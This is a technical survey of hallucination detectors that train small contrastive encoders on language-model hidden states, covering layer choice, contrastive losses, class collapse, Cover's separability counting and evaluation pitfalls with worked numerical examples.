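# Contrastive Training of Encoders that Separate True from Hallucinated Language-Model Responses

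## Hidden states, labelled answers and learned distances

A hallucinated response is fluent text from a large language model that is factually wrong or that has no support in a document the model received with the question. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing hallucination detectors, covers methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree, methods that use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and methods that use the vectors the model computes internally. Contrastively trained encoders belong to the last group. The encoder is a small network that maps a vector from inside the language model into a new space. Training places true responses near one another in that space and hallucinated responses far from them, while the language model stays unchanged. The distance from a new response to known examples then serves as a hallucination score.

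Some of these detectors separate true from hallucinated responses very well on their test data. This separation could reflect something the language model has stored about the facts, but it could also reflect wording, subject matter or the labelling method. How to interpret it depends largely on details of the procedure that are easy to overlook.

### From a question to a response vector

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of the language model GPT-3, "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest version answered that seven years of bad luck would follow. A true answer would be "The mirror will shatter". A detector processes both answers the same way, joining each to the question and running the combined text through the language model.

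*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) describes how a language model processes text. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information from the surrounding text to every token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A model with about seven billion parameters typically has around 32 layers and some 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a question and answer of 20 tokens yield 640 hidden states and about 2.6 million numbers. A longer answer yields more, but the detector needs one vector of fixed size. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) lists this difficulty among the practical obstacles to using hidden states.

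The usual solution is to keep one layer and reduce its token vectors to a single response vector. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. In these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can carry information about the whole answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) averages over the tokens instead. If the average includes the question as well as the answer, a large part of it is the same for both mirror answers.

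There is no rule for choosing the layer in advance. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected the last layer to represent mainly the next token and the early layers mainly low-level features of the input, and tried five layers from the middle upwards. The 20th of 32 layers worked best for OPT-6.7b and the 16th for Llama 2 7B. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found the best results at layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found roughly the same best layers for Llama and Mistral but later ones for Qwen, at 19 to 25 of 28. In practice, researchers try many layers and keep the best. They need to choose it on data separate from the test set, as *LUMOS* (2026) does, because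 choosing it on the test set inflates the result.

### The encoder and its distances

The response vectors for the two mirror answers enter the encoder. Mir's encoder, which is typical in size, uses two matrices. The first maps the response vector to 256 numbers, and the encoder sets the negative ones to zero. The second maps the result to 256 numbers again, which the encoder rescales to a vector of length one. Training sets the entries of both matrices using a contrastive loss, which pulls chosen pairs of vectors together and pushes other pairs apart. Mir then compares the output with an embedding from a separate sentence model. A detector can also compare it with stored answers, or with a prototype for each class, usually the mean of that class's stored answers.

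Contrastive training teaches an encoder to separate labelled responses, unlike two techniques with similar names that are easily confused with it. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no truth labels and looks for a direction in the hidden states that satisfies logical consistency between paired versions of a statement. Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks its next token.

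Three distances are commonly used. To illustrate them, suppose the encoder had only two outputs, with the true prototype at (3, 1), the hallucinated prototype at (1, 3) and the bad-luck answer at (1, 2).

- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The bad-luck answer is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 from the true prototype and 1 from the hallucinated one. Subtracting the second from the first gives a hallucination score of 1.24. If the shattering answer lands at (3, 2), its score is −1.24.
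- Cosine similarity ignores length and compares directions: it is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the lengths of both vectors. The bad-luck answer has a cosine of 0.71 with the true prototype and 0.99 with the hallucinated one. One minus the cosine serves as a distance.
- Mahalanobis distance discounts directions in which the data vary widely anyway. For a response *z* and a prototype *p* it is √((*z* − *p*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *p*)), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary separately and together. If the stored answers have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, and the two vary independently, then the bad-luck answer's gap of 2 from the true prototype on the first coordinate counts as 1, and its gap of 1 on the second counts as 2.

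The last of these requires a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand answers. Lee and colleagues saw this effect when they rescaled raw hidden states by their covariance before classifying them. AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 because the rescaling amplified noise in directions that hardly vary. A covariance matrix for 256 coordinates has about 33,000 distinct entries.

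The simplest alternative to the encoder is a linear probe, which the encoder must outperform to justify its added complexity. The probe works directly on the hidden state, without mapping it to a new space or measuring distances. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write it as sigmoid(⟨θ, *x*⟩), where *x* is the hidden-state vector, θ is the list of weights, and the sigmoid is a function that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

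### Ranking six responses

Most studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random true one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here are six responses to three TruthfulQA questions, with invented scores.

| Response | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coughing can help stop a heart attack | hallucinated | 0.9 |
| A smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck | hallucinated | 0.7 |
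| Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis | true | 0.6 |
| Cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| The mirror will shatter | true | 0.3 |
| Coughing will not stop a heart attack | true | 0.1 |

Three hallucinated and three true responses make nine hallucinated-true pairs. The hallucinated response has the higher score in all but one, the pair of knuckle answers, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a user who wants a yes-or-no verdict still has to pick a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies four of the six responses correctly, and a cut-off of 0.35 classifies five correctly.

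### What the label marks

According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of financial question answering, surveys divide hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with a given text or go beyond it. An answer can contain either error without the other. Suppose a user supplies an article on folklore that mentions the seven years of bad luck and nothing else about mirrors, and asks what the article says will happen. The bad-luck answer is faithful although it is false, and "The mirror will shatter" is unsupported although it is true.

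Datasets are labelled by different standards. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers models that answer from retrieved documents. It labels unsupported content as hallucination even where it may be true, for instance when a response says without any basis that a restaurant takes credit cards, though it adds a separate mark for such cases. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes on every question.

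The easiest way to label thousands of responses as true or hallucinated is to compare each with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues count a response as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the words it shares in order with the reference, exceeds 0.5. If the reference is "The mirror will shatter", the false answer "The mirror will melt" shares three of four words and passes with 0.75, while the paraphrase "You get broken glass" scores zero and fails. Their second criterion accepts a response if a sentence-embedding model gives it a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference. This tolerates paraphrase better, but a high cosine similarity does not guarantee that the decisive word is right.

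Another option is to use a model as the judge. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on human verdicts, and it predicted human verdicts on answers from models outside its training data with 90 to 96% accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared a ROUGE threshold and a model judge with human labels on 200 answers, chosen to include cases where the two automatic methods disagreed. Most responses that ROUGE flagged were real hallucinations, but it missed many others. The model judge agreed more closely with the human labels.

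Human annotation is the most expensive method, and annotators still sometimes disagree. In the RAGTruth data, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the exact hallucinated passages.

The encoder receives only a label for each response, not this reasoning. If the labelling rule marks short paraphrases as hallucinated, training will push them away from the true answers, and this will raise the encoder's score on a test set labelled by the same rule.

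### Supplied answers and own answers

The language model whose hidden states the detector uses did not write either of the mirror answers above; it only processed them. Ready-made answers like these are called supplied answers. The alternative is to let the model respond freely and label its answers afterwards; these are called own answers. Supplied answers are convenient because every question can have one true and one false answer, which balances the classes exactly. But a model's hidden state when it reads a falsehood may not resemble its hidden state when it produces one, and the model might never have written the supplied falsehood. Lee and colleagues, who work with supplied answers, explicitly limit their conclusions to that setting. Niu and colleagues add that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones.

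An answer is a model's own only if that model wrote it. An answer written by ChatGPT is therefore a supplied answer when a researcher feeds it to Llama and records Llama's hidden states.

Five benchmarks recur in this work:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, each written to invite a common misconception and each with true and false reference answers. Li, Patel and colleagues rearranged it into 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.
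- HaluEval contains 30,000 hallucinated samples that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write as counterparts to correct answers, dialogue turns and summaries. It also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels, of which 19.5% contain hallucinations.
- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, offers about 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents. Detection studies often leave out the documents so that the model must answer from memory.
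- RAGTruth holds 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied material. Annotators marked the unsupported words, and 43.1% of the responses contain some.
- HaluBench, from Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, has 15,000 samples, each with a context, a question and an answer, including questions from finance and medicine. *Token-Guard* (2026) lists HaluEval and RAGTruth among its sources, so a detector trained on either may meet familiar material there.

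How far wording alone gives away the answer in such collections is a separate problem.

### The first detector of this kind

The supervised approach goes back to April 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell posted their paper on the classifier SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, not a logistic regression probe as Lee and colleagues describe it. It outputs a probability that a statement is true and doesn't use distances, so it is not contrastive.

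Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from relying on facts about one subject. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The same classifier reached 54% on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the larger models' hidden states held information useful to the classifier that BERT's embeddings lacked.

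Azaria and Mitchell also tested statements the model wrote itself, which many later studies did not do. OPT-6.7b wrote 245 factual statements, three people checked them, and a classifier trained only on the supplied statements scored them. The AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the standard cut-off of 0.5 was only 64% because the classifier labelled too many statements true. Choosing a cut-off of about 0.88 on part of the data raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, and they had no good explanation for this.

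## What contrastive losses do to two classes

Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on one statement at a time, comparing its output with that statement's label. A contrastive loss compares responses with one another, so the result depends on both the labels and which responses the researcher chooses to compare. To detect hallucinated responses, researchers usually start with four losses from image recognition and apply them to hidden states with small changes.

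### Four losses

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, defined a loss on pairs. The researcher marks each pair as similar or dissimilar, and *D* is the Euclidean distance between the encoder's two outputs. With a margin *m*, the loss is

- ½*D*² for a similar pair,
- ½ max(0, *m* − *D*)² for a dissimilar pair.

Suppose the margin is 1 and two true answers, "The mirror will shatter" and "Coughing will not stop a heart attack", are 0.6 apart. As a similar pair, they add ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 to the loss. If the bad-luck answer is also 0.6 from the shattering answer, that dissimilar pair adds ½ × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.08. A dissimilar pair more than 1 apart adds nothing.

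Training changes the encoder in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Hadsell and colleagues compare the effect to springs. One spring pulls a similar pair together at any distance, with a force equal to that distance, here 0.6. Another pushes a dissimilar pair apart with a force of *m* − *D*, here 0.4, which falls to zero at the margin. Without the push, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by sending every response to the same point. Mir's encoder uses a variant of this loss based on cosine similarity, with a margin of 0.3.

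The triplet loss compares the distance from an anchor *a* to a positive *p* of the same class with its distance to a negative *n* of another class. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used it in *FaceNet* to train a face-recognition system. The loss is max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*), where *m* is the margin. If a true answer lies 0.9 from another true answer and 1.1 from a hallucinated one, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.3. FaceNet uses squared distances, which would give 0.81 − 1.21 + 0.5 = 0.10. The gradient pulls the anchor towards the positive and away from the negative until the negative is farther away than the positive by the full margin, at which point the gradient becomes zero.

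The triplet loss depends only on the difference between an example's distance to a member of its own class and its distance to a member of the other class, so a class can stay spread out as long as the other class is farther away. Schroff and colleagues preferred it because a pairwise loss pulls all the faces of one person towards a single point. They did not compare the two losses directly.

Most triplets soon satisfy the margin, and the encoder then learns nothing from them, so Schroff and colleagues looked for hard ones. They searched within batches of about 1,800 faces because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would have dominated the hardest cases in the whole training set. They favoured negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. Hallucination data carry the same risk. When a word-overlap rule labels the paraphrase "You get broken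 glass" as hallucinated, that answer probably lies close to the true ones, and a search for hard negatives will pick it repeatedly.

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each anchor with a whole batch at once. All outputs have length one, so the product *z*·*z*′ of two outputs is their cosine similarity. For an anchor with output *z*, the loss is

−(1/|*P*|) Σₚ log [ exp(*z*·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(*z*·*z*ₐ/τ) ].

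Here *P* is the set of other responses in the batch with the anchor's label, the sum over *a* includes every response except the anchor, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction in brackets is one positive's share of the batch's total similarity. The shares below are for a true anchor in a batch with three other responses, at two temperatures.

| Other response | Cosine with anchor | Share at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 1 |
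|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 | 95.2% | 44.7% |
| Hallucinated, near | 0.5 | 4.7% | 33.1% |
| Hallucinated, far | 0.1 | 0.1% | 22.2% |

The loss is −log 0.952 ≈ 0.05 at τ = 0.1 and 0.81 at τ = 1. In the gradient, each hallucinated response pushes the anchor away with a weight equal to its share, and each true response pulls with a weight of 1/|*P*| minus its share. The near hallucinated response pushes about 55 times as hard as the far one at τ = 0.1, but only 1.5 times as hard at τ = 1. A low temperature thus concentrates training on easily confused cases without a separate search for them, but it gives mislabelled responses the same extra weight as informative ones.

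Khosla and colleagues used a temperature τ of 0.1 and found that very low values made training numerically unstable. When they moved the average inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. With one positive and one negative, their loss reduces approximately to a triplet loss with a margin of 2τ.

The last of the four losses replaces comparisons between responses with comparisons to prototypes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed it for classes with only a few examples each. They turn the distances to the class prototypes into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the negative distances and divides by their sum. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, use a version with cosine similarities, in which

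*p*(true) = exp(κ*s*ₜ) / (exp(κ*s*ₜ) + exp(κ*s*ₕ)).

The similarities of a response to the true and hallucinated prototypes are *s*ₜ and *s*ₕ, and κ is a concentration that works like an inverse temperature. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability *p* that the response is true is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 at κ = 10 and 0.55 at κ = 1. If the response is true, the loss at κ = 10 is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13. The gradient pulls the response towards the true prototype and away from the hallucinated one with a strength of κ(1 − *p*), which is about 1.2 here and falls as *p* approaches one.

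Snell and colleagues also showed that with squared Euclidean distance this classifier is linear in the encoder's output. With the earlier prototypes at (3, 1) for true and (1, 3) for hallucinated, the bad-luck answer at (1, 2) has squared distances of 5 and 1, a difference of 4. Weighting its coordinates by −4 and 4 and adding them also gives 4. The two calculations agree for every point because the squared length of the response's vector cancels when one squared distance is subtracted from the other. A prototype detector is therefore a linear probe placed after the encoder, and anything it can do beyond an ordinary linear probe has to come from non-linear steps inside the encoder.

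### How the choice of pairs decides what the encoder learns

An experiment by Hadsell and colleagues shows how much the learned map depends on which pairs are treated as similar. They took 6,000 images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 and added copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels in either direction, for 30,000 images in all. They trained on these images twice with the same loss but different similar pairs. In the first run, the similar pairs were images with nearly the same pixels, and the trained network sorted new images into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. In the second run, they added pairs that linked each image to its own shifted copies and to those of its neighbours. Position then had no visible effect on the map, and shifted copies of the same character landed close together.

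For hallucination detection, a contrastive loss can push apart the true and false answers to the same question. This holds the topic fixed, though not length or phrasing. If the question is about mirrors, for example, both answers are too, so a feature that records only the topic has the same value for both and cannot separate them.

Pairs of this kind are not enough by themselves, because they do not fix the direction of the separation. For example, the encoder might put the true mirror answer at (1, 0) and the false one at (−1, 0), but the true knuckle answer at (−1, 0) and the false one at (1, 0). The two answers in each pair are 2 apart, so with a margin of 1 the loss is zero. But the true and false answers have the same mean, (0, 0), and this arrangement does not help classify an answer to a third question.

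Marking true answers to different questions as similar removes this freedom. The encoder must now place "The mirror will shatter" and "Coughing will not stop a heart attack" close together, so it has to discard subject matter and find something the true answers share. Training can use a common feature of truth if the hidden states contain one, but it can equally use any other property that true answers tend to have. Among the six example responses in the AUROC table, for example, two of the three true ones contain the word "not" and none of the hallucinated ones do.

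Pulling hallucinated responses together also assumes that errors resemble one another. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" gives a value from the wrong row of a table, the bad-luck answer repeats a superstition, and the claim that the restaurant takes credit cards adds a detail missing from the source document. A language model may not represent these three errors alike. A triplet loss that uses only true responses as anchors avoids the assumption, because it lets hallucinated responses scatter as long as they stay away from the true ones. The standard supervised contrastive loss pulls each class together, and so does a softmax over two prototypes.

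A dataset of 1,000 questions, each with one true and one hallucinated answer, contains a million true-hallucinated pairs, but only 1,000 of them share a question. In a random batch of 256 answers, an anchor has about a 13% chance of appearing with the other answer to its question. Nearly all the pairs that the loss pushes apart are therefore answers to different questions. If the hallucinated answers come disproportionately from certain subjects, as they may when a model answers freely, the encoder can lower its loss by recognising those subjects. To keep the topic fixed, researchers have to put both answers to each question in the same batch.

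### Collapse to two opposite points

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that, for outputs on a sphere, the supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum only when every class shrinks to a single point and these points are equally spaced, as far apart as the sphere allows. The proof assumes classes of equal size and an encoder flexible enough to put every training example anywhere on the sphere. Three classes form an equilateral triangle around the centre. Two classes, such as true and hallucinated responses, sit at opposite ends of a diameter, with a cosine of −1 between them.

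*Perfectly Balanced* (2022) calls this outcome class collapse and also idealises the encoder as "infinitely powerful". *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same result for a related loss whose denominator excludes responses from the anchor's own class.

The theorem requires only that the classes have equal size, so it holds whatever the labels mean. If a researcher shuffled the labels of 500 true and 500 hallucinated responses, the optimum would still be two opposite points. Graf and colleagues proved that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, leads to the same arrangement as contrastive training when the outputs have bounded length.

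Actual networks only approach this state. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Graf and colleagues measured a supervised contrastive loss of 824.731 against a theoretical minimum of 824.487. The architecture can also make the optimum unreachable. Their network set negative numbers to zero in its last step, so no two outputs could be more than 90 degrees apart, and none could be opposite. Mir's encoder applies this operation between its two matrices instead of at the end, so its outputs can point in opposite directions.

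Meaningless labels are also harder to fit in practice than the theorem might suggest. Graf and colleagues replaced a growing share of the CIFAR10 labels with random ones and counted the training steps needed to classify every training image correctly. With cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted labels. With the supervised contrastive loss it grew faster, and beyond 80% corruption the network did not reach zero training error within the 100,000 steps allowed. They attribute this to a wrong label affecting every pair that includes the image. This is some evidence that contrastive training makes arbitrary labels harder to fit, but the effect is modest, since the network still fitted the training set perfectly when most of the labels were random.

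An encoder can be trained without expensive labels by only pulling together altered copies of the same response, but theory offers little support for this with two classes. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) proved that training without labels and a form of supervised contrastive training produce similar representations when there are many classes. Their bound on the discrepancy contains a factor that, for large batches, is about a thousand times larger with two classes than with a thousand.

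### Why a clean training plot proves nothing

Even without an encoder, a linear probe can separate arbitrary labels if it has enough coordinates to work with. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. The points have to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, the number of labellings that such a boundary can separate is

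2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Three points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. Four points give 14 out of 16. If the four are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. In general, a flat boundary can separate every labelling of up to *d* + 1 points.

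Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points that a line can separate yields one or two separable labellings when a new point is added. It yields two if a separating line can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of that line puts the point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. In the plane, six of the eight labellings of three points allow such a line, so four points have 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings.

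If hidden states with 4,096 coordinates are in general position, a linear probe can separate up to 4,097 responses under any labelling. With more responses, the share of labellings it can separate stays near 100% at first, then falls to one half at 8,194. Li, Patel and colleagues assembled 5,918 TruthfulQA pairs, few enough that a probe could separate practically every random assignment of "true" and "hallucinated" to them, with a training AUROC of 1.0. An encoder with about a million adjustable weights has even more freedom to fit arbitrary labels. Two clean clusters in a plot of the training responses are therefore no evidence that the labels correspond to anything in the language model.

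Cover also asked how such a boundary would classify a new point. In the example with three points, six of the eight labellings leave the class of a fourth point ambiguous, because some separating lines put it on one side and some on the other. Cover's formula implies that, with random labels, almost every new point is ambiguous until the number of training points exceeds twice the number of dimensions. The ambiguous share falls to one half when there are about three times as many training points as dimensions, or roughly 12,300 responses for hidden states with 4,096 dimensions.

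Cover pointed out that this analysis ignores how points of one class may bunch together and how a training procedure may place the boundary midway between the classes. In practice, both can make a detector work on new responses with far fewer training examples than the count suggests. Only tests on new responses can show whether true and hallucinated responses bunch in this way.

### A learned metric in two dimensions

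When the classes do differ, an encoder can help separate them by changing the weight given to each direction. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, which vary independently within each class. The average hallucinated response exceeds the average true one by 2 on both coordinates, so the mean-shift direction is (2, 2). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 100, perhaps because it depends on subject matter, and the second has a variance of 1.

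The obvious detector projects each response onto the mean-shift direction by multiplying both coordinates by 2 and adding the results. The class averages of this score differ by 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. Its variance is 2² × 100 + 2² × 1 = 404, so its standard deviation is 20.1. Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation gives a standardised gap of 8/20.1 ≈ 0.40. If the scores are Gaussian (bell-shaped), AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC here is therefore about 0.61, not much better than chance.

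Dividing each weight by the variance of its coordinate gives weights of 0.02 and 2, which changes only the weight on the noisy coordinate. The averages now differ by 0.04 + 4 = 4.04, and the variance of the score is also 4.04. On the same responses, the standardised gap rises to 2.01 and AUROC to about 0.92.

In matrix notation, the improved weights are Σ⁻¹(μₕ − μₜ), where μₕ and μₜ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, uses these weights. The gap of 2.01 is also the Mahalanobis distance between the two averages, √(2²/100 + 2²/1). Subtracting a response's squared Mahalanobis distance to the hallucinated average from its squared distance to the true average gives the same weighted sum, up to an added constant and a factor of 2, because the quadratic terms cancel. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, no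 other score achieves a higher AUROC.

A contrastive loss can produce this weighting without anyone computing a covariance matrix. On the first coordinate, the average squared distance is 200 between two responses from the same class and 204 between two from different classes. On the second, it is 2 within a class and 6 between classes. Pulling same-class pairs together therefore shrinks the first coordinate, which barely reduces the separation between the classes, whereas shrinking the second would reduce it a great deal. If a linear encoder divides the first coordinate by 10, Euclidean distance in the new space equals Mahalanobis distance in the old one.

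An encoder that beats the raw mean-shift direction may have learned only weights that a logistic regression probe can find directly, so the probe is the fairer baseline. Lee and colleagues report that the hallucination signal in real hidden states is largely a shift of the mean.

The gain depends on estimating the averages and variances well. Suppose the hidden state has 4,000 further coordinates on which the classes do not differ, and a researcher has 2,000 responses per class. The measured averages on those coordinates will still differ slightly by chance. Weighting by the inverse variance puts these chance differences on the same scale, however small the coordinate, and together they add about 4 to the variance of the score. The standardised gap falls from 2.01 to 1.42 and AUROC from 0.92 to about 0.84, even if every variance is known exactly. Errors in the variances lower both further.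 The drop in AUROC that Lee and colleagues saw after rescaling is this kind of effect.

### Scoring a new response

After training, the encoder is fixed, and a detector needs a rule that turns the encoder's output for a new response into a score. Khosla and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoded examples and mention prototypes and nearest neighbours as alternatives that need no further training. A nearest-neighbour detector finds, say, the ten stored responses closest to the new one and uses the fraction that are hallucinated as the score.

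If training has collapsed each class to a point, the three methods give nearly the same ranking. They can disagree sharply when a class has several clusters. For example, if the true responses lie around (0, 0), half the hallucinated ones around (3, 0) and the other half around (−3, 0), the hallucinated prototype falls at (0, 0), on top of the true one, so distances to the two prototypes can't separate the classes. A linear classifier also fails, because no straight line has both hallucinated clusters on one side and the true cluster on the other. Nearest neighbours does separate the classes, but it requires storing the encoded training responses. Comparing the methods on held-out data is therefore a rough check on whether hallucinations form one group.

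All three methods also return a score for responses unlike anything in training. The prototype softmax depends only on the difference between a response's similarities to the two prototypes. A response with cosines of −0.2 to the true prototype and −0.4 to the hallucinated one therefore gets the same probability of truth, 0.88, as one with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4, although the first resembles neither class. The collapse theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only describes where the training responses end up.

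Results from image recognition give little reason to assume that contrastive training transfers better than ordinary classification. Khosla and colleagues reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet with a contrastively trained ResNet-50, against 78.2% for the best comparable cross-entropy result. When they reused the trained networks on twelve other image datasets, the contrastive network averaged 84.3 and the cross-entropy network 84.7.

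Researchers need held-out tests to settle what the theory leaves open, and the value of those tests depends on what is held out. Both answers to a question should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the encoder can be trained on a test question. Shuffling the training labels provides a useful control, since an encoder trained on shuffled labels may separate its training responses well but should score close to 0.5 on unseen questions. A detector trained on real labels that scores 0.9 on those questions has learned a regularity that extends beyond its training set. That regularity may just be length or negation if the false answers throughout the dataset are longer than the true ones or contain fewer negations, and testing on new questions from the same dataset will not reveal this.

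## Encoders trained on supplied answers

Researchers need both a true and a hallucinated answer to every question to put them in the same batch, but a language model answering freely will often give only one of the two. They usually prepare both answers in advance and have the model read them. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, calls such data synthetic, as distinct from natural data, in which the errors arise while a model does its ordinary task.

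In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) built datasets of both model-generated and supplied answers for the same three tasks. For the model-generated sets, Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked every response. The share with a hallucination ranged from 28% for the summaries to 70% for the conversations, and the annotators agreed only moderately. In the synthetic sets, which used supplied answers, the share was 50% for every task. Supplying answers saved less labour than it might seem, because ChatGPT produced the altered facts for the conversations and many of them had to be corrected by hand.

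Supplied answers also allow controls that are hard to arrange otherwise. In the conversation and restaurant examples, CH-Wang and colleagues changed the source text but not the response. "Close to The Sorrento you can find Clowns pub" became a hallucination once they deleted the attribute "pub" from the source. The same response can therefore appear in both classes. Researchers can also give identical texts to several language models and compare the models' hidden states directly. Lee and colleagues chose supplied answers to exclude differences that arise when each model generates its own text.

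Supplied answers are easiest to produce from templates. Aiersilan completed prompts such as "The capital of France is" with either "Paris" or "Berlin", and probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. The set has 400 items but covers only 78 facts, so it must contain several versions of the same facts. A score on such a set is a poor guide to how well probes would do on harder material.

One detector that uses supplied answers trains an encoder with a contrastive loss, and another computes a distance without training an encoder. TruthX, a method for editing hidden states, also learns from supplied pairs.

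### Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics

Mir introduced Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics in October 2025. The method uses GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, which is very small by current standards. The model processes statements such as "The French Revolution began in 1789" and "The French Revolution began in 1812". Mir averages the tokens' hidden states at each layer and calls this attention-weighted pooling, although the weights only exclude padding.

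Mir's two-matrix encoder maps this mean to 256 dimensions. A second network of the same design maps a 384-number embedding from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder, into the same space. Mir calls this the "ground-truth embedding". With *s* as the cosine similarity of the two outputs, the loss for one item is

- (1 − *s*)² if the item is factual,
- max(0, *s* + 0.3)² if it is hallucinated.

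| Similarity *s* | Loss if factual | Loss if hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| −0.4 | 1.96 | 0 |

A factual item adds to the loss until *s* reaches 1, and a hallucinated item adds to it until *s* falls to −0.3, where the two outputs are about 107 degrees apart. The total loss is the mean of the two classes' average losses. It compares each statement's hidden states with its own sentence embedding. Although the data include true-false pairs, the loss never compares the two statements in a pair.

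After training, Mir follows a statement through the layers and computes three quantities from the projected hidden states *h*:

- Alignment is the similarity *s* at each layer.
- Velocity is the distance between the projections at neighbouring layers, ‖*h*⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − *h*⁽ˡ⁾‖.
- Acceleration is the cosine between one such step and the next. It measures whether the path keeps its direction, not whether it speeds up.

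Mir tested the hypothesis that factual statements follow smooth paths that converge on the truth, while hallucinated ones oscillate and drift away. The dataset mixed TruthfulQA answers with synthetic statements and had 1,000 items, 484 factual and 516 hallucinated. Mir used 800 items for training and 200 for validation, and describes no separate test set.

A logistic regression on the trajectory measures reached an AUROC of 0.96 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92. The largest gap between the classes was in maximum alignment, with a Cohen's *d* (the standardised gap between class averages) of 2.97. Clustering without labels recovered the classes with 89% accuracy, but the features came from an encoder that Mir had trained with labels.

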